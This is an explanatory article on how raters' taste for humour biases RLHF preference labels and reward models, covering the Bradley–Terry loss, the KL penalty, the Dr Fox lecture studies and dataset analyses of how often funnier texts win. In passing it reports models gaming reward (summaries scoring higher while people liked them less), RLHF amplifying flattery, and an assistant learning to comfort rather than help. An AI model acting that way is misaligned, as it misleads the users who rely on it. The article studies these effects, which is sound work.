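# How raters' taste for humour biases preference labels and the reward models trained on them

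## From a choice between two texts to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' texts. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which text people will prefer, and developers then adjust the language model until its texts score well with the reward model. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for success, such as explaining something clearly, because most people can still tell which of two explanations is clearer.

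People sometimes choose a text because it is longer, looks tidier, agrees with them or makes them laugh, even when the other text is better. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists length, formatting and flattery among the biases that pass easily from these choices into the finished model. It does not list humour, which researchers have studied much less. Raters have a humour bias if they systematically favour the funnier text by more than its humour improves the answer.

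### The training pipeline

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the method for language models, developed at OpenAI. The model was given a short excerpt from a book as a prompt and wrote four continuations. A continuation is any text that a language model writes after a prompt, such as an answer to a question. Raters, the people who compare the texts, picked the best of the four. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed the method further for summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to general requests with OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

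The InstructGPT pipeline started with a prompt, usually a request that a customer had typed. A model already trained on human demonstrations produced several continuations of the prompt, which differed because the model sampled its words at random. A rater ranked the continuations, and the developers split the ranking into preference pairs. Each pair consisted of two continuations of the same prompt and a label recording which one the rater ranked higher. Raters ranked four to nine continuations at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The developers fitted a reward model to the pairs from about 33,000 prompts.

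In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. It writes continuations for another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable. This step uses no new human labels. The reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, and they reflect whatever the reward model learned from the raters' choices, right or wrong.

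About 40 contractors compared texts for InstructGPT. Other raters are unpaid. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing users two replies side by side, and visitors to the public site Arena voting between two models' answers. He also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both texts in a pair can be wrong.

Raters also often disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* the figure was 66.9%. Some of that disagreement comes from pairs that are nearly equal in quality, where a mild liking for jokes could determine which text a rater chooses.

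### The formula, the loss and the training objective

A reward model takes a prompt and a continuation and returns one number, r. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For two continuations A and B of the same prompt,

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

P(A chosen) is the probability that a rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the texts' scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

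Rearranging the formula shows that r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds of A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the rater picks A to the chance that the rater picks B. Reward differences are therefore measured in log-odds. A score on its own has no meaning, since adding 10 to the score of every continuation of a prompt changes none of the predictions. The InstructGPT developers used this freedom to shift the scores so that their human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

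To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust its parameters to make the following loss small:

loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The average runs over all preference pairs in the data. In each pair, r(chosen) is the score of the text that the rater picked and r(rejected) is the score of the other one. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen text scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen text scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model gets most wrong add the most. Each adjustment raises the scores of texts that raters picked and lowers the scores of texts that they passed over.

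All this assumes that a text has one fixed score for everybody. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects that people's preferences drift, depend on how the comparison is framed, and can fail to be transitive. For example, a rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Developers accept the approximation because they can optimise a single number.

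The policy's training then has this objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a continuation that the policy writes for it, π is the policy (that is, the probabilities it assigns to continuations), and π_ref is the same model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

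KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the average taken over the policy's own texts. It is zero as long as the two models assign the same probabilities. The weight β sets the price of moving away. A continuation that the policy has become twice as likely to write carries a penalty of β × 0.69, so with β at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the doubling costs about 0.07 units of reward.

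According to Ziegler and colleagues, the KL penalty preserves variety in the output, helps keep the text coherent and on topic, and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that as the policy moved further from its starting point, its summaries at first improved and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of flattery, writes the weight of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in its formulas means a weak penalty and strong pressure toward reward.

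*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which fits the same choices without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly so that chosen texts gain probability relative to rejected ones.

### Humour bias and its neighbours

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. A plain reply gives the whole procedure: blot up the wine, rinse with cold water, work in some detergent, then wash. A witty reply opens with a joke congratulating the tablecloth on its first vintage, then goes straight to the detergent. Most raters pick the witty reply, even though it omits the blotting and a reader who follows it may spread the stain.

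Quality means how well a text does what the prompt and the rating instructions ask for. This prompt asks how to clean a tablecloth, so the plain reply has the higher quality. Humour may still have some value here, since it can make instructions more pleasant to read, and a rater can fairly give credit for that. Humour bias is how much more often raters systematically choose the funnier text than its quality justifies, where quality includes the value of the humour for that prompt.

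A single vote for the witty reply does not show humour bias, and even a majority is ambiguous. Some raters may not know that a wine stain needs blotting, and they would have missed the omission in a dull reply too. A better test compares two replies that both leave out blotting, one with the joke and one without. If the joke adds more votes than its value to someone with a stained tablecloth justifies, the excess is humour bias.

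Random error, unlike a taste for jokes, favours neither text. Raters get tired, misread a sentence or press the wrong button. Take a pair on which careful raters would split 80 to 20. If one vote in ten is flipped at random, the split becomes about 74 to 26. The same text still leads, though by less, and the random variation around that split shrinks as labels are added. A bias toward jokes pushes votes in one direction, so a hundred thousand labels with the same bias only estimate the biased split more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters working under stress, noting that a persistent shift in one direction can survive the averaging even if every rater errs independently. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it rather than measurements, but the argument depends only on the shift having a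 direction, so it also applies to humour.

There is evidence that errors in real labels are partly directional. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns judgements of harm, so it isn't evidence about jokes in particular, but it does make purely random error a poor default assumption about labels.

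Preferring the funnier text can also be legitimate. If the user had asked for a joke about a wine stain, the witty reply would be the better one. Rating instructions can likewise make the cheerful or funny text the right choice. Ziegler and colleagues told some of their raters to reward "positive and happy" continuations, so choosing the cheerful text was correct. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (2024) includes an instruction to judge which of two summaries better captures the "humor, wit, or entertainment value" of a forum post, and there the funnier summary should win. Even without such an instruction, entertainment arguably deserves some weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model that is "simply more fun" as a real gain for its users.

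But most prompts neither ask for humour nor rule it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where no single answer is correct. For example, one user may like a detailed reply that another finds too long. Readers differ over jokes in the same way. An experienced host who already knows to blot spilled wine loses nothing by getting the witty reply, and enjoys the joke. Any estimate of humour bias therefore depends on a prior judgement of how much humour suits the prompt, and reasonable people will judge that differently.

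### Only the choice reaches the reward model

A rater might have a precise reason for preferring the witty reply, and might even write it down, but the reward model's loss uses only the two texts and which one the rater chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT raters also gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 7 and noted, among other things, whether it failed to follow the instruction or made up facts. The loss uses none of these notes, and none of them was about humour. Lambert reports that early work at Anthropic let raters express degrees of preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then reduced those degrees to chosen or rejected.

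The two replies about the tablecloth differ in tone, length, vocabulary and whether they mention blotting. The label applies to all these differences at once, so we can't tell from that pair alone whether the raters liked the joke or the absence of blotting. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, trace the problem to the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all the differences between two options as equally plausible causes of the choice. A person reading the same data would find some causes more plausible than others. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State, and we assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A reward model can separate such causes only by comparing many pairs in which they occur apart, so it may separate them poorly if the funny texts in the data also tend to be short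 or slangy.

Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem with copying instead of humour. They had asked raters for accurate summaries without repetition. The trained model copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on forum posts and 98% on news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. This preference was partly justified, because a copied sentence is usually accurate. But the researchers also suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick substitute for checking accuracy, and they concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn. They discovered this by reading the policy's summaries, since it was not visible in the labels.

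Pairs like the one about the tablecloth do occur in real data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a reward model can accurately predict which text a rater will choose without showing why. They built a method that searches a dataset for recurring differences between the two texts in a pair, then tests which differences are associated with being chosen. In a collection of Reddit posts, one difference it found was a witty joke or one-liner in place of advice. Reddit users slightly favoured the joke, while raters in some other datasets tended to reject it.

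## Why raters pick the funnier text, and when that is a mistake

A rater who picks the witty reply about the tablecloth may have valued the joke more than the advice to blot, or may not have noticed that the advice was missing. Which happened depends on the instructions, how hard the texts are to check and what the rater wants from the task. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from studies of confident writing and entertaining lectures, so applying it to jokes requires a further inference.

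### Vague instructions and hidden errors

If the instructions ask only which text is better, the rater has to decide what "better" means. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told one group of raters to judge by "whatever criteria you think are important" and to imagine how happy they would be with each reply if they had sent the prompt themselves. A good joke makes people happy, so a rater who rewards it is doing as instructed.

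More specific wording helps only so far. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A fourth could take it to mean enjoyable to talk to. Asking the same question twice would not expose this rater, who would answer consistently. Some developers write far more detailed instructions. Those for InstructGPT, which Lambert recovered after OpenAI deleted them, contain pages of guidance on helpful, truthful and harmless text. He treats it as an open question whether raters follow such guidance or their own values.

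Many raters have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychological research in which people formed a preference only when asked for one, from whatever considerations came to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. The researchers attributed 14 of the 44 cases to such shifts in what the rater had in mind, and they accept that preferences are likely to be stable when one text is clearly better. They did not study humour, but a joke is hard to overlook and probably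 comes to mind sooner than a missing step.

Readers get a joke within seconds, but they may have to look something up to find a factual error. Hosking and colleagues had raters score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in pairs. They paid £0.30 per pair, and the raters' median earnings were more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. A second group, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for ten kinds of error in the same texts. Its members agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect) than about whether a text refused the request (0.94).

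The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while getting a fact wrong or misrepresenting something in the prompt lowered them much less. When the researchers slipped in a text that a model had written for a different prompt, raters scored it below its neighbour more than 97% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference. The raters were paying attention, but mostly to what they could see without checking.

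### When liking a text makes it seem accurate

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality spreads to judgements of other qualities. The misplaced texts in the same study had the opposite effect. A summary of the wrong article can still be true, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but they marked these texts more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the raters formed a low opinion at first sight and then expected to find errors.

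In a further experiment, the researchers tested tone directly by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Paid raters marked the errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Tone of the text | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
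| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers judged factual errors to be about twice as common in the authoritative texts as in the cautious ones. The paid raters found them less than a third as often. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but that cannot explain why raters missed so much more in the authoritative ones. The researchers concede that their own error judgements are not strictly unbiased.

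The experiment shows that tone can change how many errors raters see, though it tested confidence rather than humour. Wit could have the same effect if it makes a writer seem clever, or the opposite effect if it makes the writer seem less serious and prompts raters to check the text.

Raters may also favour jokes because they are bored. Comparing texts for hours is dull, and a paid rater may welcome a joke more than a user with a practical problem would. Visitors to Arena, who vote without pay, may come partly for amusement. Both ideas are guesses, and Lambert lists the difference between paid and volunteer raters among the open questions about preference data. If the guess about Arena is right, a vote for the funnier text may be correct for the visitor who cast it and still mislead a developer whose users mostly want instructions.

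### The Dr Fox lectures

Education researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because students' ratings of lecturers can affect salaries and promotions. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published an experiment in which a distinguished-looking actor lectured as "Dr Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), he had an impressive invented biography, and his one-hour lecture was full of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant humour and meaningless references. He gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. None of them realised that it was nonsense, and on a questionnaire they called it clear and stimulating.

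The experiment had no comparison lecture, so nobody can separate the effect of the jokes from that of the biography. According to Walker, more than 90% of the listeners said that the talk had stimulated their thinking, but the researchers did not ask whether they had understood it or test what they had learned.

Ware and Williams (1974) filled some of these gaps in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, with stories and padding in place of the material they cut. The actor gave it at each level of content in two styles, one expressive (with enthusiasm, humour, friendliness and charisma) and one flat. Each of the 207 students watched one version with no introduction to the speaker, rated it on 18 items and took a 26-question test. Their mean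 scores were as follows.

| Teaching points | Expressive: rating | Expressive: test | Flat: rating | Flat: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Students who watched the flat lectures rated them 13 points lower when the number of teaching points fell from 26 to 14. Students who watched the expressive lectures gave similar ratings however little the lecture covered, and the small differences could be due to chance. Yet their test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as the lectures covered less, so their ratings did not reflect how much less they had learned.

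The expressive style also improved the test scores. Students who heard four teaching points from the expressive lecturer did as well on average as students who heard 26 from the flat one. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the expressive lecturer's students had learned more or had just tried harder on the test. Either way, an expressive lecture deserved part of its higher rating. The narrower error was that the ratings did not reflect how much content the expressive lecturer had left out.

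*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes a repeat of the experiment with the original video and several groups of students. They enjoyed the lecture as much as the first audiences had, but did not believe they had learned from it. People can apparently separate enjoyment from benefit when asked about each, but a rater who may only say which text is better cannot report the two separately.

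Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from two studies in which some students had an incentive to learn the material and others did not. In the condition most like a real class, expressiveness raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content raised the ratings of his knowledge. Among students with no incentive to learn, expressiveness influenced every kind of rating, and exam performance, more than content did. More recently, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, in *Teacher’s nonverbal expressiveness boosts students’ attitudes and achievements*, found in three experiments with 1,465 participants that expressive online lecturers received better evaluations and their students learned more. That study concerned nonverbal behaviour, so it is better evidence about lively delivery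 than about jokes.

### From lectures to short texts

Research on teaching materials is more relevant to written replies. Educational psychologists call interesting but irrelevant additions "seductive details", and a joke unrelated to the lesson is one example. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* combines 177 results from 50 studies and finds that such details reduce learning by a small amount, 0.16 standard deviations on average. A typical student who had the details would score at about the 44th percentile of students who did not. Comprehension suffered most, followed by recall and the ability to apply the material elsewhere.

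An earlier meta-analysis by Sundar and Adesope found that the detail did more harm when it stayed in view, as a joke on a screen does, and more harm on paper than in digital formats. According to *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), a Washington State University press release, the simplest explanation is that the detail distracts students from the lesson. A joke at the top of a reply could distract a rater from a missing step in the same way. But these studies measured what students learned, and a person can learn slightly less from a text without preferring it.

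Dr Fox's listeners heard an actor's voice and watched his face for an hour, while the joke about the tablecloth's first vintage takes up one sentence of a chatbot reply. The listeners also had no second lecture to compare with his. A rater comparing the two tablecloth replies can see the word "blot" in one, which should make it easier to notice that the other leaves it out. Side-by-side reading helps less with false statements, since the second text may not mention the fact in question. Hosking and colleagues showed their raters two texts at a time, and the raters still marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

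The result on incentives probably transfers best to raters. A paid rater resembles the students who had no reason to learn, because the rater will never have to clean the tablecloth. Attention checks and the threat of losing payment can make a rater read carefully, but they don't give the rater a use for the information. Only data on preference labels can show how much jokes shift them.

### The argument that funnier is better

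One can also argue that raters who choose the funnier text are not making a mistake. Users enjoy wit, and enjoyment is part of what makes a reply good. Raters are much like users, so their choices show what users would like. On this view, a label favouring the funnier text is right, and a developer who corrects it is replacing everyone else's taste with their own.

Users enjoy wit, and enjoyment is part of a response's quality, but it can be a small part. Someone trying to open a bottle of wine can enjoy a joke about the vintage and still care more about getting the wine out. The same joke can irritate someone whose guests arrive in ten minutes.

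The weak point in the argument is the claim that raters' choices show what users would like. Raters may share users' sense of humour, but they can enjoy the joke without having to rely on the advice. In his lecture, Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a choice is not the same as a preference. A rater who chose the witty reply without noticing its missing step did not prefer a joke to a clean tablecloth.

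The argument holds for only some labels. Three questions help to identify which: did the prompt invite humour, would the rater keep the choice after seeing the omitted step, and would the user return to the answer that worked?

A prompt can invite humour without asking for it. Lambert shows his students two poems that models wrote in response to "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One plays on goldfish's supposed three-second memory. The subject is already comic, so a reader who prefers that poem for its joke is judging it by something the prompt invited. A request to explain a biopsy result does not invite humour. The tablecloth question falls somewhere between, depending partly on the user's tone. Someone who writes that the tablecloth has had a glass too many would probably welcome a joke in return, but still wants to know how to clean it.

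To apply the second question, a researcher could tell the rater that the witty reply leaves out the blotting and explain why blotting matters. If the rater switches to the plain reply, the original choice rested on an oversight. If the rater still prefers the witty reply, perhaps because everybody knows to blot a spill, the choice is a considered one and the argument for humour holds in that case. There is indirect evidence that some raters would switch. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters had just searched for errors, their overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than other raters' scores did.

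But this test has its own bias. If people form their preferences from whatever is on their minds, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, a rater may switch only because the researcher has just mentioned blotting. A fairer version would mention the joke too and ask the rater to weigh it against the blotting.

The third question concerns the user's later experience. Suppose the user has tried both replies on two stained tablecloths and spills wine again a month later. Most people would go back to the reply that got the stain out, even if the other one had made them laugh more. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar conflict in medicine, where a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a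 user may enjoy jokes in instructions but still wish to choose instructions for other reasons.

Return visits alone would be a poor measure of whether an answer helped, because people also come back to things that amuse them. Someone has to check whether the answer worked. With a stain, a recipe or a computer repair, the user can usually tell within a day. A poem or a wedding toast may work precisely because people enjoy it, so the user has good reason to go back to the funniest one.

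## How far humour sways preference labels

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena voters chose the funnier text in about 69% of the pairs in which a language model detected a difference in humour, but only one pair in twenty had such a difference. A second analysis of existing labels, which Movva and colleagues first released in October 2025, searched for recurring differences. Both analyses include data from Arena and PRISM, so they are not fully independent evidence.

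### Letting the data suggest the features

Researchers who test whether raters like features named in advance, such as humour or politeness, miss any feature they did not think of. Movva and colleagues get the features from the data instead. They analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, where correctness might decide most of the labels.

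An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtract text B's list from text A's. The result captures how the two texts differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that is trained to rebuild the list from just 32 numbers, called features. On average, only four of the 32 may be nonzero per pair, so the network does best if it uses its features for differences that recur across many pairs. One feature might be positive if only A has a joke, negative if only B does, and zero if both or neither do.

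Next, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is unusually large and ask for a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". They do this five times with different examples. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 new pairs for each description and marks which text fits it better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance.

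The last step uses the human labels. For each feature, the researchers fit this formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is A's word count minus B's, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The fit picks the values of α, β and γ that best match the raters' choices. β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen among pairs with the same difference in length. Without the length term, β for jokes would be too low, because one-liners are short and many raters like long texts.

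Finally, the researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often the formula predicts A will win when A has more of the feature than when B does. They had shuffled the order of the texts, so neither position had an advantage. A 3-point change for jokes therefore means that the text with the joke wins about 51.5% of the time and loses 48.5% against a text of the same length.

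A dataset can reveal a taste for jokes only if some of its pairs have a joke in one text and not the other. Movva and colleagues call the differences between texts in a dataset its "measurable preferences", and the differences that predict the labels its "expressed preferences". They found a feature about jokes in the Reddit data, but their lists for Arena, PRISM, HH-RLHF (a dataset from Anthropic about helpful and harmless replies) and Community Alignment (a dataset of conversations about values) include none. A likely reason is that people wrote the Reddit comments, whereas language models wrote the texts in the other four datasets, and models seldom joke when asked for advice.

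### Jokes in place of advice on Reddit

The Reddit data come from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset in which each post serves as the prompt and two comments under it stand in for a model's responses. Readers' upvotes determine which comment counts as chosen. Movva and colleagues followed the dataset creators' advice and used only pairs in which the chosen comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They also took no more than 1,000 pairs from any one subreddit.

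An upvote differs from a paid rater's choice because nobody asked the voters which comment answered the post better. Like paid raters, though, most voters don't need the advice themselves. The rule about upvotes also discards pairs of comments with similar scores, where a mild liking for jokes is most likely to change which comment wins.

The table gives the joke feature alongside some others. Each change in win rate is in percentage points and allows for length.

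| Data | What the text does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | offers a joke or one-liner in place of guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Reddit | offers a curt, dismissive quip without practical advice | −3 | 10% |
| Reddit | gives a brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |
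| Arena | uses Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Formatting has a far larger effect on Arena than jokes do on Reddit. In log-odds, the unit of reward differences, formatting adds about 0.38 and a joke about 0.06. The joke's 3-point effect could also be due to chance. After correcting for the number of features tested, the researchers found that only 12 of the 25 Reddit features reliably predicted the votes, and 15 had larger effects than the joke.

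On the other hand, 3 points may understate the effect of wit. The feature describes a joke that replaces the guidance, as if the reply about the tablecloth consisted only of the line about the first vintage. Leaving out the guidance should lose votes, so if the win rate doesn't fall, the joke must be winning some back. Two other kinds of comment in the table also lack advice but aren't especially witty, and they lowered the win rate by 3 and 12 points. If wit were the only difference between them and the joke, it would add between 6 and 15 points. This is a rough guess because a dismissive quip may lose votes for being rude rather than for being unfunny.

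The description "joke or one-liner" may also fit its feature loosely. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between a feature and the marks GPT-5 mini gave from its description averaged 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect fit. If the joke feature is typical, many of the pairs it picks out contain no real joke, which would probably pull the estimate toward zero.

Raters can have strong tastes in both directions that an average doesn't show. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs rather than lists lowered a text's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. People differ at least as much over jokes as over formatting. The Reddit figure also combines many subreddits, and a one-liner that does well in a forum about television may do badly in one about tax law.

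### Datasets that disagree about jokes

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so a feature learned from Reddit has no exact counterpart elsewhere. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote fixed descriptions and used an LLM judge, a language model that compares or annotates texts in place of a person. The judge, again GPT-5 mini, marked which text in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset fitted each description better. The researchers then estimated the change in win rate as before, controlling for length.

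Responses that made a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice won more often on Reddit and Arena and less often on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, including jokes, exclamations and emojis, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

These raters' other preferences make the split less surprising. In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity raised a text's win rate by 14 points, and substantive advice instead of a brief, enthusiastic affirmation raised it by 6. PRISM's participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke can offend more easily than in casual conversation. Neutral, formal language that avoided partisan phrasing raised the win rate there by 9 points.

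A vote against a joke also does not prove that the rater dislikes humour. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a text's win rate on Community Alignment by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that these texts lost because sustainability had little to do with the request. For example, a user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the losing text opened by saying that sustainability should come first. Jokes in HH-RLHF may lose because they are also irrelevant. If so, the raters judged quality correctly, and their labels are not biased for or against humour.

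This disagreement matters because developers often combine datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways. Arena voters reward jokes and HH-RLHF raters punish them, so in a mixture of the two datasets, jokes might have no effect on average.

### How often the funnier text wins

Findeis and colleagues start from a fixed list of 40 traits, one of which is "uses more humour". Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and picks the text that shows more of the trait, or answers that both or neither do. The researchers then compare these picks with the human labels and calculate the trait's strength:

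strength = κ × relevance, where κ = 2 × agreement − 1.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one of the texts. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the same text as the judge. κ is a form of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. For humour, it equals 1 if raters always choose the funnier text, 0 if they choose it half the time and −1 if they never do.

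Multiplying by relevance ranks rare traits lower. On Arena, being more offensive has a κ of 0.74, the highest of all 40 traits. But the judge saw a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so the trait's strength is 0.005.

The table gives the results for humour. The percentages in the third column follow from κ.

| Dataset | Pairs that differ in humour | Raters chose the funnier text | κ | Strength |
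|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 5% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| MultiPref | 2% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| PRISM | 1% | 42% | −0.16 | 0.00 |

The Arena sample has 10,000 English conversations from summer 2024. MultiPref has about as many, with labels from experts and non-experts, and PRISM has around 8,000.

All three strengths are close to zero. On Arena and MultiPref, this is because the two texts seldom differ in humour, not because raters hardly care about it. Structured formatting has a strength of 0.17 on Arena because it differs in 71% of the pairs, but voters chose the more structured text in only 62% of those pairs. When the texts differed in humour, voters chose the funnier one 69% of the time. Humour is therefore the better predictor in pairs where it differs, although formatting matches many more of the labels in the dataset.

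The samples behind these percentages are small. Five per cent of 10,000 pairs is about 500, so chance alone could move the Arena figure by around 4 points in either direction. The PRISM figure comes from about 80 pairs, too few to tell whether its raters dislike humour or are indifferent to it. Strength also does not control for length, unlike the method of Movva and colleagues. Arena voters chose the longer text 58% of the time, so if the funnier texts also tended to be longer, length would explain part of their lead.

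Humour is also easy to overlook because it is rare. Findeis and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs from MultiPref with two tools that search for differences without a preset list of traits. One was their own earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, and the other was VibeCheck, a tool by Dunlap and colleagues for finding differences in style that people can perceive. The tools produced traits such as clarity, creativity, tone and level of detail, but none about humour. If 2% of the pairs differ in humour, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 such pairs.

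### LLM judges don't agree on what is funny

All these figures depend on which text a language model judged funnier. In a separate experiment on ten chatbots, Findeis and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They gave each chatbot the same 500 prompts and paired its texts with those of an older model, GPT-4o. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, marked which text in each pair had more of each trait. A positive strength means the judge rated the newer chatbot funnier than GPT-4o.

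For GPT-5.3-Chat, the strength of humour was 0.03 with Gemini as the judge and 0.46 with Claude. The gap was also wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.06 and 0.34) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.06 and 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the judges nearly agreed, at 0.01 and 0.00. A researcher who used only Claude's scores would conclude that several chatbots have become much funnier since GPT-4o, but Gemini's scores suggest that they have barely become funnier.

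The judges seem to differ mainly over how much wit a text needs before it counts as humorous. Strength can never exceed relevance, so Claude must have seen a difference in humour in at least 46% of the pairs with GPT-5.3-Chat. Gemini probably saw one in far fewer. Two of the researchers had similar trouble with other traits when they annotated 101 pairs. They usually agreed on which text showed more of a trait, but they agreed less on whether the trait was relevant. For politeness, their agreement on relevance was barely better than chance.

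Favouritism towards models from the judge's own company is a less likely explanation, because Claude's humour scores exceeded Gemini's by an average of 0.24 for OpenAI's models and only 0.12 for Anthropic's own.

Gemini supplied the humour annotations for Arena, MultiPref and PRISM, so the 69% on Arena applies to humour plain enough for Gemini to detect. A judge with Claude's lower threshold would probably find humour in many more pairs, and voters may care less about faint humour than about obvious jokes. The researchers checked Gemini against their own annotations on ten traits, and its picks matched theirs 88% of the time on average, but humour was not one of the ten. Movva and colleagues' comparison across datasets has a similar weakness because it relied on GPT-5 mini alone.

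### What else comes with a joke

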